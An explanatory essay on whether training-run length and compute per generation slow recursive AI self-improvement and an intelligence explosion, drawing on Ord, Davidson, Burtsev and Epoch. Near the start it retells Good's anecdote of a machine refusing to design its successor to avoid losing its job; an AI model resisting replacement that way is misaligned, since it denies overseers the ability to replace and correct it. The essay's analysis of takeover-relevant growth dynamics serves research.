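# Training time and compute per generation as limits on AI self-improvement

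## How successor models are trained and why the cycle may limit self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. The idea is decades old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn much as a child does. His argument is mostly about one machine designing another, but he also mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't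 want to lose its job. He remarked that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Today's AI systems improve mainly by replacement. Each system is built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights in a training run, a continuous process of adjusting them on a set of chips until the model is finished. To get a much better model, the developer usually trains a new one to take over the old one's work, a process called successor training. The alternative is a self-edit, a change that a system makes to its own code, prompts, tools or weights without training a new model from scratch. If progress requires training runs that last weeks or months, AI may improve itself far more slowly than in much of the earlier writing about AI, which imagined a program using self-edits to rewrite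 itself almost at once. How much more slowly is an open question that depends on how the training cycle works.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that writers use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. The loosest covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, use a much stricter sense in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserving the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes both self-edits and the building of successors, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it. Ord's broad sense suits a question about speed, because a long training run delays the gain no matter who designed it.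 However, improvement should count as recursive only if the system gets better at producing improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, note that a system can get better at its tasks round after round without doing so.

### One generation, step by step

A generation starts with research. People, and increasingly AI systems, propose changes to the model's design, data or training method and test them on small models, because full-sized trials would cost too much. Economists call the computing power used for these trials experiment compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of the same name, reports that small models score no better than chance on some tasks and that noise can hide the differences between two candidates. To make decisions from small models despite these problems,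 the team pooled related tasks, built substitute measures that work at small scale, and either added test questions or dropped the noisiest tests. This research takes both calendar time and compute. Developers also collect and clean training data during this period, which still takes a great deal of human labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The lab then settles on a training recipe, which covers the model's size and design, the data mixture, and the training schedule. Choosing it takes discussion and judgement but hardly any compute. The choice commits the lab, because once a long training run is under way, a better idea about the basic design usually has to wait for the next model.

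Pretraining comes next. In this first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, which takes a lot of calendar time and compute. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 512 chips for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days. These figures include restarts after crashes. A short stage on selected higher-quality data added a day and a half, and another stage that taught the model to handle long documents added about a day. The team counts about 47 days in all.

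A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant or researcher. Developers make it useful through post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. They show the model worked examples, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

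Post-training can be slow even when it involves relatively little arithmetic. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, puts pretraining at roughly 235,000 of about 250,000 chip-hours and post-training at only 4,000. During post-training, the chips did well under 10% of the arithmetic they could have done. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts one token at a time, and the chips repeatedly wait for each other and for the grading. Neither Olmo 3 nor EngGPT2 is a frontier model, so these figures illustrate the kinds of work involved but are a poor guide to how much time and compute a leading lab devotes to each.

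After training, the lab tests whether the new model is better than the old one and safe to use. The tests use some compute, but reading the results, investigating odd behaviour and deciding what to do about it take mostly time.

A generation ends only when the lab puts the new model to work in its own research. Running the model takes inference compute, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies as the compute that matters for automating research, rather than the compute used to train it. The lab no longer has to wait for the model, but each copy working as a researcher occupies chips for as long as it runs.

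In the Anthropic Institute's account, Favaro and Clark divide the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean). By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Favaro and Clark report that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. They say that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still takes compute. If AI systems come to build their successors unaided, they expect the pace to depend on how much compute is available or on the discovery of more efficient ways to use it.

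The steps also overlap, because researchers keep looking for better methods while a model trains, and several models may be at different stages at once. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, using a recipe they already had. Substantial new research ideas would have lengthened the schedule, so 56 days is less than a full generation.

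### Software progress, effective compute and generation time

A new generation of models can be better than the last because the lab used more chips or because it used them more effectively. Software progress means the second kind of improvement, in which better algorithms, data and training methods yield more capability from the same chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill include post-training methods, synthetic data and ways of using more compute at runtime, as well as training algorithms. People who worry about very fast self-improvement usually have in mind a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

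To put the two sources of progress on one scale, researchers multiply them. They count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and define

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, efficiency has doubled, and a run of a given size counts for twice as much effective compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Including growth in chips and spending, effective compute for training has recently risen about tenfold a year, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

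A better training method improves a lab's AI researchers only after a training run, whereas a more efficient way of running existing models can give the lab more AI researchers on the same chips the same day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, separate these two kinds of efficiency for a related reason. More efficient inference gives a lab more automated researchers, while more efficient training gives it more capable ones, and nobody yet has a good way to convert one into the other.

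Generation time is the time from one improvement in AI's research ability to the next improvement that it helped to produce. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it is the time from one birth, infection or fission to those it causes. Suppose a lab starts to use a new model in its research in January. Ideas that the model helped to find go into a training recipe in April, the training run ends in July, and the successor joins the research in September. The generation time is eight months. The release interval is the time between two public launches. It could be much shorter, because the lab may have launched three other products in between, and it would reveal little about the feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes a similar delay in a mathematical model, defined as the whole interval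 before an improvement leads to higher research productivity through a tested successor.

Different feedback loops have different generation times. Ord's list includes AI that designs better chips, AI that improves the next model's pretraining, AI that fine-tunes its own weights, and AI that changes its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. The chip loop is the slowest because factories take years to build. A new model every few months is fast by comparison, which is why Chan and colleagues describe software feedback as fast. But it is slow compared with changing a harness, which a system could in principle do in minutes.

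### The argument

Concern about training time has been discussed for a while as the problem of retraining. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which AI already does all of the research. In that case, improving the software and training a new model on it are separate steps, and speeding up the first does not remove the second. Forethought treats the shortage of compute as a separate objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Chan and colleagues also separate the two in their list of four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, of which they think training runs are the most significant.

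Time and compute can also support a single argument, and it is stronger than either objection alone:

1. Large gains in capability require a newly trained model. Better prompts and tools get more out of a model, but on this view they cannot take it far beyond what its training put there.
2. Training such a model takes months. Chan and colleagues give three months or more for current runs.
3. More chips cannot shorten the run much. Training is a long series of updates to the weights, and each update starts from the result of the one before.
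4. The run uses compute that research also needs. A chip that is training the successor is not testing an idea or running a copy of an AI researcher.
5. Cheaper substitutes do not replace the full run. A lab can experiment on small models, train a new model on the outputs of an old one (distillation), or build on existing weights, but sooner or later it has to train at full scale.
6. Gains compound only once per generation. A model can help to design a much better successor, but that successor's extra ability contributes nothing to research until it exists.

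Improvement through successors would then be far slower than improvement through self-edits. If each generation takes six months, gains can build on each other twice a year, while a system that made a useful change to itself every week could build on its gains 52 times.

The conclusion compares two speeds, so it does not rule out acceleration. Each generation could bring a larger gain than the last, and progress could still be very fast by historical standards. The argument also depends on assumptions that could fail. If self-edits alone can deliver large gains, the length of a training run matters much less. If a lab can compress a three-month run into a week by adding chips, training time becomes less of a limit, though the lab still has to obtain the chips. And if researchers can learn nearly as much from small experiments as from a full run, research can advance between runs, but producing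 the better model still requires a full run.

### When only time is short, and when only compute is

Pretraining uses up the calendar and the chips together, which makes it easy to treat the two limits as one. They can come apart.

Training time can be a limit even when compute is not, as the work after the first Olmo 3 release shows. Ettinger and colleagues improved their 32-billion-weight model by continuing its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. The extension took more than a third as long as the original 56-day training, but used only about 8% of the chip-hours the full cluster could have supplied over those 56 days. A lab with 1,024 chips could have kept about 800 of them on other research throughout, giving up little experiment compute, but it would still have had to wait three weeks for the finished model.

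Compute is the only bottleneck when a lab has many short trials to run and none depends on another's result. The Olmo 3 team trained two versions of the model side by side in the training stage that uses selected data, each on 512 chips, and finished in about a day and a half, including evaluation. Comparing twenty versions on the same 1,024 chips, two at a time, would take about fifteen days. With ten times as many chips, the team could run all twenty at once and finish in about a day and a half.

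## What the length of a generation does to growth

The argument from training cycles depends on gains compounding only once per generation. How much this slows progress depends on the kind of growth that would otherwise occur.

If an AI's rate of improvement stays proportional to its capability, its capability grows exponentially. At a rate of 100% a year, an AI whose gains feed back into research twice a year is 2.25 times as capable after one year as it was at the start. If the gains feed back every week, it is 2.69 times as capable. Compounding 26 times as often therefore yields about 20% more capability. After ten years the weekly version leads by a factor of only about six, by which time both have grown more than three-thousandfold.

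Now suppose that the rate of improvement rises with the square of capability, so that an AI twice as capable improves four times as fast. With two rounds of feedback a year, capability reaches 2.6 times its starting level within a year. With weekly rounds it reaches about 19 times, and with continuous feedback it goes to infinity at the end of the year. Ord notes that compounding generally matters much more when growth is faster than exponential. The length of a generation therefore matters most for the software intelligence explosion, where progress is supposed to accelerate.

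### Why a fixed generation time rules out a singularity

Many recent mathematical models of self-improvement come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. With r equal to 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a fixed ratio, and that is enough to reach infinity on a particular date. If k and the starting level are both 1 and r is 2, going from A to 2A takes 1/(2A) years. The successive doublings take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into one year. In general the time to infinity is

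t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1)),

where A₀ is the starting level, and this is finite whenever r exceeds 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

An exponent above 1 can follow from fairly modest assumptions. Ord derives it from a standard economic model of research, in which A measures how efficiently AI software uses chips and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the amount of AI labour. The exponent r is 1 + λ − β, where λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers getting in each other's way and β for good ideas becoming harder to find. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The singularity represents growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the equation, such as a physical limit, constrains it.

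In this model, though, an improvement makes every AI researcher better the moment someone finds it, and nobody has to train anything. To represent a feedback loop that takes time, Ord replaces the smooth curve with steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where n counts generations and f gives the gain from each one. Take f(A) = A², the same square law that reached infinity within a year. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Those are enormous gains, but if every generation takes the same time, capability never reaches infinity, and no choice of f can change that. Only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. A smooth equation with a fixed delay, in which today's rate of improvement depends on capability one generation ago, has no singularity either.

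Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, as it would in a singularity. The smooth equation dA/dt = A log A grows this way. Only a narrow range of smooth equations does, but when generations have a fixed length, every accelerating process does. A long training cycle therefore rules out a singularity but still allows progress to accelerate.

### Generations that get shorter

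A better AI might also build its successor sooner. Ord lets the generation time vary, writing T(n) for the length of the nth generation, and proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum of the generation times, T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + …, converges to a finite total;
- the sum of the gains from each generation diverges to infinity.

A singularity, in which capability passes every level within a limited period, occurs if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. Both conditions are necessary, however strongly the other is met. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. The generations shrink towards zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and there is a singularity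 even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. The total in that case is about a century, so the singularity need not be near. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the generations shorten, rather than on how much each one adds.

The idea that growth could explode because each improvement takes less time than the last is forty years old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985) assumed that a human community of computer scientists halves the cost of computing every four years. Once there was an equally large community of artificial scientists, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial scientists, who would shorten the interval again. Ord retells this as a series in which one doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after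 that takes half a year, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Solomonoff himself used smooth equations, which combine to

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R,

where c is the size of the whole computer science community, a sets the normal pace of technical progress, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. The c² term produces the singularity, as it does when r is 2. If the spending would take ten years to match the human community at starting prices, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those years instead. His equations also contain no delay for designing and manufacturing each new generation of hardware.

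The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Suppose one loop takes 100 days and doubles capability. A year fits 3.65 loops, so capability grows about 12.6-fold a year. If capability here means effective compute, that is only a little above the roughly tenfold yearly growth of recent years. If each loop instead takes 10% less time than the last (100 days, 90, 81 and so on), the lengths add up to 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 days, and infinitely many loops fit into that period. This schedule becomes absurd near the end, because each loop takes a tenth of the time left. With ten days to go, the lab has one day to design, train, test and deploy a new model, and with one day to go it has under two and a half hours.

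Suppose no loop can take less than 20 days. The sixteenth loop takes 20.6 days and ends at about day 815, and every later loop takes 20 days. By day 815, capability has doubled 16 times, to about 65,000 times its starting level, compared with 256 times for a lab whose loops stayed at 100 days. From then on growth is exponential, so there is no singularity, but capability still doubles every 20 days. That is about 310,000-fold growth per year, far faster than anything in the history of AI.

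That example generously assumes that a loop still doubles capability when the lab has only a fifth of the original time. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss how a lab could shorten its training runs. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the lab could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more powerful. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, an unlimited number of runs takes 20 months in total. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. They leave open the possibility that a lab can't both shorten its runs and keep progress accelerating, since both use the same efficiency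 gains.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and describes how an explosion might go if they can't. At first, human researchers alone produce exponential growth (phase 0). As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential (phase 1). Once the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than in phase 0 (phase 2). Finally, growth slows as capability approaches some ceiling, giving the curve an S-shape (phase 3).

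The steady exponential growth in phase 2 depends on each generation improving capability by the same proportion. If each one added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If the proportion kept rising because faster research produced more discoveries per generation, growth would remain faster than exponential even at the floor.

A floor on generation time is therefore weak protection. Ord warns that the speed of progress could be dangerous even if the growth curve keeps its shape. If AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human-only pace. The practical difference between a floor of 20 days and one of six months is large, and the mathematics can't determine where the floor is.

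### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasts of AI progress usually use doubling times, which mix up two things. If a generation takes time T and multiplies capability by a factor G, the doubling time is

D = T / log₂(G).

If each 100-day generation doubles an AI system's capability, capability grows about 12.6-fold a year. Weekly self-edits that each improve capability by 5% produce almost exactly the same growth, because 5% a week also compounds to a doubling in about 100 days. Weekly self-edits therefore produce faster growth than these 100-day generations only if their gains stay above about 5% each.

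Doubling times can also fall while generations stay the same length. If successive 100-day generations multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time drops from 100 days to 50 and then 25, but the lab still releases a new model every 100 days. An outside observer could easily mistake this for a loop that is speeding up. Ord describes a capability measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't lead to a singularity if the pattern continues. He also shows that past measurements cannot establish whether a singularity is coming, because the condition for one covers the entire future course of the process.

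Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress looks exponential in the odds themselves. Generation time avoids this problem because it is a duration. Ord suggests that requiring leading labs to report their generation times may be good policy, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

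### A delay slows the feedback without switching it off

Burtsev studies what happens to a small gain in AI's research capability as it works its way through later generations. It can grow from one generation to the next or fade away. Which of these happens depends on a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how strongly a gain in capability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the boost were lost. χ is the fraction of that boost that reaches a working successor after evaluation, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly progress becomes harder as capability rises. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5, and a small gain leads to a later gain 1.5 times as large. If R is below 1, each gain is smaller than the one before.

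The length of a generation appears nowhere in R. In Burtsev's basic model, then, long training runs can't turn a self-amplifying process into a fading one. They could do so indirectly if waiting reduced χ, for example because discoveries went stale before a lab could use them. Otherwise the delay affects only the speed. If an extra gain grows at rate λ, then

λ/(vσ) + 1 = R e^(−λτ),

where τ is the delay between an improvement and its return as better research, and v is research throughput, the speed at which capability is already advancing. With no delay the solution is λ = vσ(R − 1), so doubling the throughput doubles the rate of amplification, and there is no upper limit. With a delay, the term λ/(vσ) shrinks towards zero as throughput rises. That leaves R e^(−λτ) = 1, which gives

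λ = ln(R)/τ.

At this limit, the gain is multiplied by R once per delay. The research takes almost no time, so nearly all the time is spent waiting for the next model.

With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, an extra gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year, or 125%. If vσ is 1 per year, it grows by about 34% a year. Raising throughput tenfold lifts that to about 97%, close to the limit. Without the delay, the same increase would have raised growth from 65% a year to nearly 150-fold a year. This result is the strongest support that any of the models gives to the argument from training cycles, because past some point more researchers and experiments hardly help, and only a shorter cycle does.

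However, the limit applies only to small gains around an existing path. Burtsev also measures capability on a logarithmic scale of cost, so even steady progress on it is exponential in ordinary terms. His reference simulations show that the limit still allows rapid progress. Those with feedback all have a half-year delay and differ only in the strength of the feedback, a. He labels two points on the capability scale artificial general intelligence (broad competence across a set of tasks) and artificial superintelligence (substantially greater performance on them). Without feedback, the AI takes 72 years to get from the lower point to the higher. This falls to about 12 years with a at 3 and to 0.45 years with a at 15.

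That last figure is shorter than a single delay, so throughout the crossing the feedback comes from capability the AI had half a year earlier, when it was still below the lower point. One generation of very productive research is enough to carry it across. Burtsev offers the scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts, since no one has directly measured a, and 15 is simply a value that makes the transition fast. Still, they show that counting generations is not enough, because a rule that gains compound twice a year doesn't limit how large each gain can be.

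### Five doublings become six

Davidson tried to quantify the effect of training time in a rough research note for Forethought, a research organisation, in March 2025. He assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, and starts from N, the number of times software must double before software progress becomes twice as fast. His best guess for N is about 5, although he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. In the smooth equation, r is 1 + 1/N, so an N of 5 corresponds to an r of 1.2.

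Suppose that a generation takes twelve months, nine for improving the software and three for training the model. After five doublings of software efficiency, research takes half as long, or four and a half months. If training still takes three months, the generation lasts seven and a half months, so the pace has less than doubled. To shorten the generation to six months, the lab must also halve the training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the operations, instead of a better model with the same number. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency, rather than the five needed if training took no time.

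The same reasoning turns any N into N + 1, so retraining slows acceleration most in the scenarios that would have been fastest. When N is 5, r drops from 1.2 to about 1.17. Progress still accelerates because r is above 1, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. When N is 1, an extremely explosive case, the number of doublings rises to 2 and acceleration takes twice as long.

Retraining matters much more in a simple spreadsheet model that Davidson also built. The model begins when a lab has just trained the AI that automates research, using 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, and the training chips are free for further progress. Without retraining, all the chips go to research and each new algorithm improves the AI immediately. With retraining, half go to research and half to further training. The table gives the months until capability reaches infinity in the model, and the last column shows the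 slowdown that the N + 1 rule predicts.

| Doublings needed to double the pace (N) | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run | Slowdown under the N + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months | 1.7 times |

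With an N of 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days, and to 10 months if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter beforehand or AI can improve a lot without retraining. The exact numbers deserve little trust, since the note gives growth in effective training compute after 200 days as 13 times in a table and 100 times in the text.

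### Why the two analyses disagree

Davidson attributes the difference between the two analyses to their starting training times. The N + 1 rule assumes that runs get shorter as research gets faster, so a 100-day run would already be down to about ten days by the time software progress is ten times as fast as today. The spreadsheet starts at that tenfold pace with the run still at 100 days, as if full automation had arrived suddenly. Starting with a 30-day run gives a slowdown between the two. On this account, the faster and more surprising the arrival of automated research, the more training time would slow progress.

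A second difference is that the spreadsheet takes chips away from research for training, which the N + 1 rule leaves out. Davidson describes cumulative research as doubling in about 30 days with all the chips and about 60 days with half of them. Halving the speed of research would by itself stretch the 5-month explosion to about 10 months, which is also the figure for a 30-day first run. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the extra training also makes the AI more productive. But it suggests that much of the slowdown comes from sharing the chips, and less of it from waiting for the run than the totals imply.

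In the spreadsheet, the lab doesn't have to train each model from scratch either, despite the note's title. New training adds to the AI's existing training, and the AI improves a little every day, so there are no generations in Ord's sense and no 100-day periods in which the researchers stay the same. A lab that had to train each model from scratch would have to wait longer than these figures suggest.

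### Testing the assumptions

The N + 1 rule treats research and training as alternating steps, though Davidson acknowledges that they overlap. A lab that keeps working during a run has a better recipe ready when the run ends, but the old model does that work, and its discoveries can't improve research until the next run ends. If a lab trains one model after another in 100-day runs, an idea that arrives just after a run starts goes into the next run and improves research almost 200 days later. An idea that arrives just before the next run starts takes a little over 100 days. The average is 150 days, or one and a half times the length of a run. Overlap therefore increases the gain per generation, but a generation still takes at least as long as a run.

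A more fragile assumption is that the lab can always turn greater efficiency into shorter runs. To do so, it must divide the work of training among its chips well enough to finish in half the time, and Davidson says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't. Physical limits partly determine how short a run can be. Once runs reach their minimum length, the sixth doubling can't shorten them further, so the rule no longer applies and Ord's phase 2 begins. In the twelve-month example, if training could never take less than three months, the lab would produce only four generations a year even if research were instantaneous.

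Both of Davidson's retraining calculations leave out gains that need no retraining, which could shorten the delay. More efficient ways of running a model, better prompts and tools, and other improvements after training could make the AI researchers more productive while the next model is still in training. Davidson thinks these gains could allow a very fast explosion if they are large. If they are small, his figures for the delay still hold, apart from the problems with overlap and compression.

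### Why retraining almost disappears from a later forecast

Davidson and Tom Houlden included retraining in a larger Forethought model in August 2025, and it made almost no difference to the results. They ran many simulations of progress after full automation with the stock of chips held constant, and replaced N with N + 1 to allow for retraining. The chance that AI makes at least three years of progress (at recent rates) within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. The chance of at least ten years of progress within one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without.

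Retraining can hardly make AI progress faster. The small increases arise because Davidson and Houlden apply their adjustment symmetrically. When progress accelerates, the lab uses some of its gains to shorten training runs, which weakens the acceleration. The adjustment also weakens any slowdown, because the lab can let its runs get longer again. In their simulations, progress always slows eventually as software approaches its limits, and the weaker slowdown offsets the weaker acceleration.

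They also state that their estimate of the initial speed already accounts for training time, so the adjustment affects only how the speed changes afterwards. Almost everything then depends on that initial estimate. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes this between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, or a doubling about every 11 days. They based this range on several methods, including surveys of researchers, a breakdown of possible sources of speed-up and a simple economic formula. As they present them, none of these has an explicit term for the length of a training run.

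An 11-day doubling time is hard to reconcile with a 100-day training run. Software would double about nine times during the run, and in the model each doubling immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. This includes more efficient ways to run existing models, so some doublings could take effect without a new model, but the others would have to wait for the run to end. The median case holds only if most of the gains need no new training, or if training runs already last days rather than months when full automation arrives.

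## How long training runs last and how far apart generations come

Training a frontier model has taken months. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing how long it had trained. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the run at 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, figures that the research firm SemiAnalysis worked out from leaked data. Chan and colleagues give three months or more for runs in 2026.

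Developers of open models publish their schedules, but they train on a smaller scale. The Olmo 3 team reports that pretraining took 47 days. That run took about half as long as GPT-4's but used only around a fiftieth of the chip-hours. Run length varies much less than total computation because bigger projects also use more chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2025 that training time for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. The estimate is based on 38 models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The sample includes only models whose training time Epoch could estimate, so labs that reveal nothing about their runs don't affect the trend.

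Training runs have become longer partly because a lab can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. According to Transformer, Epoch analyst Josh You estimates that a pretraining run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for months. A lab with half that many could do the same work in twice the time. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but argues that this source of growth will soon run out because runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

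### Why very long runs don't pay

A lab that starts training today commits itself to today's chips and algorithms. If it waits, it can start with better ones but has less time to train before any given date. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a simple model. A lab has a fixed sum to spend and wants to do as much training as it can by a deadline T. It buys its chips and starts at time S, so it trains for T − S years. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at rate g, the total computation per dollar by the deadline is

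F = H₀ e^(gS) (T − S),

where H₀ is the computation per dollar per year at time zero. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best run length is

L = 1/g.

If the lab starts one week later, its chips are better by a fraction equal to g times one week, but the run is shorter by a fraction equal to one week divided by L. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first fraction is larger, and the two are equal when L is 1/g.

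In this formula, g is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, so g is 0.281 and the best run lasts about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to delay a run, because a lab more or less fixes its training method at the start. The best measurement they had was a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, which adds 0.541 to g. With g at 0.822, the best run lasts 1.22 years, the "14 to 15 months" in their headline.

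They warned that the figure for algorithms was the weakest part of the estimate, since it came from computer vision rather than language models and was probably too low. Epoch's 2025 calculation uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, up from about 1.7-fold in the earlier one, and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in the computation that a dollar buys. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Almost all of the drop from over 14 months to under nine comes from the higher estimate for algorithms.

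The table applies the same formula to several sets of assumptions. The rows for algorithms alone leave out better chips.

| What improves while the lab waits | g per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only (2022 estimate) | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms (2022 estimates) | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget (2022 estimates) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms (2025 estimates) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
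| Algorithms alone (2025 estimate) | 1.10 | 10.9 months |
| Algorithms alone, ten times as fast | 11.0 | 33 days |
| Algorithms alone, doubling in efficiency every 11 days | 23.0 | 16 days |

A growing budget shortens the best run length if the lab has to buy all its chips before starting. Epoch left budgets out in 2025 because it thinks a lab can add new chips during a run, so it doesn't need to wait for the money. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the lab adds chips during the run but keeps its original algorithms. The best length in that case is 10.2 months at the 2022 growth rates.

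If Epoch's trend continues, frontier training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length grows 1.4 times a year on this trend, which implies that a typical frontier run lasts about six months in May 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with a minimum of three months.

The limit is also soft. In the model, a run half as long as the best one still gets 82% of the best run's effective compute by the same deadline, and a run twice as long gets 74%. With the 2025 growth rates, a three-month run gets about 67%. A lab that cares about speed could therefore settle its training recipe more than five months later and lose about a third of the effective compute. The model doesn't include any benefit from doing so, because it covers one training run at a time and leaves out how the finished AI system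 might help with the next.

### Do developers actually plan this way?

Records of past runs suggest that developers mostly don't choose the best length for a training run. In data on runs up to 2023, the average run used a chip design about two and a half years old, so developers were hardly waiting for the newest hardware. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, almost in proportion to their length, whereas at the best length a slightly longer run would have gained very little.

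Part of the problem is how the model treats hardware. New chips come out a year or more apart, so a lab that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. The lab also keeps its chips after the run ends, but the model counts their full cost toward that one run. Epoch AI studied five chip designs, Nvidia's V100 and newer, that developers no longer use for frontier training, and found that the median design was used to train frontier models until about 3.9 years after its release.

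Dropping hardware from the calculation still leaves a limit, because even a lab that never buys another chip commits to a training recipe at the start of each run, and better recipes keep appearing. Algorithmic progress alone gives a best run length of 10.9 months, so the objection raises the limit by about two months. The objection is a stronger criticism of the calculation as an account of how developers make decisions. They may pay more attention to how fast the AI model is still improving and how many customers they would lose by launching late.

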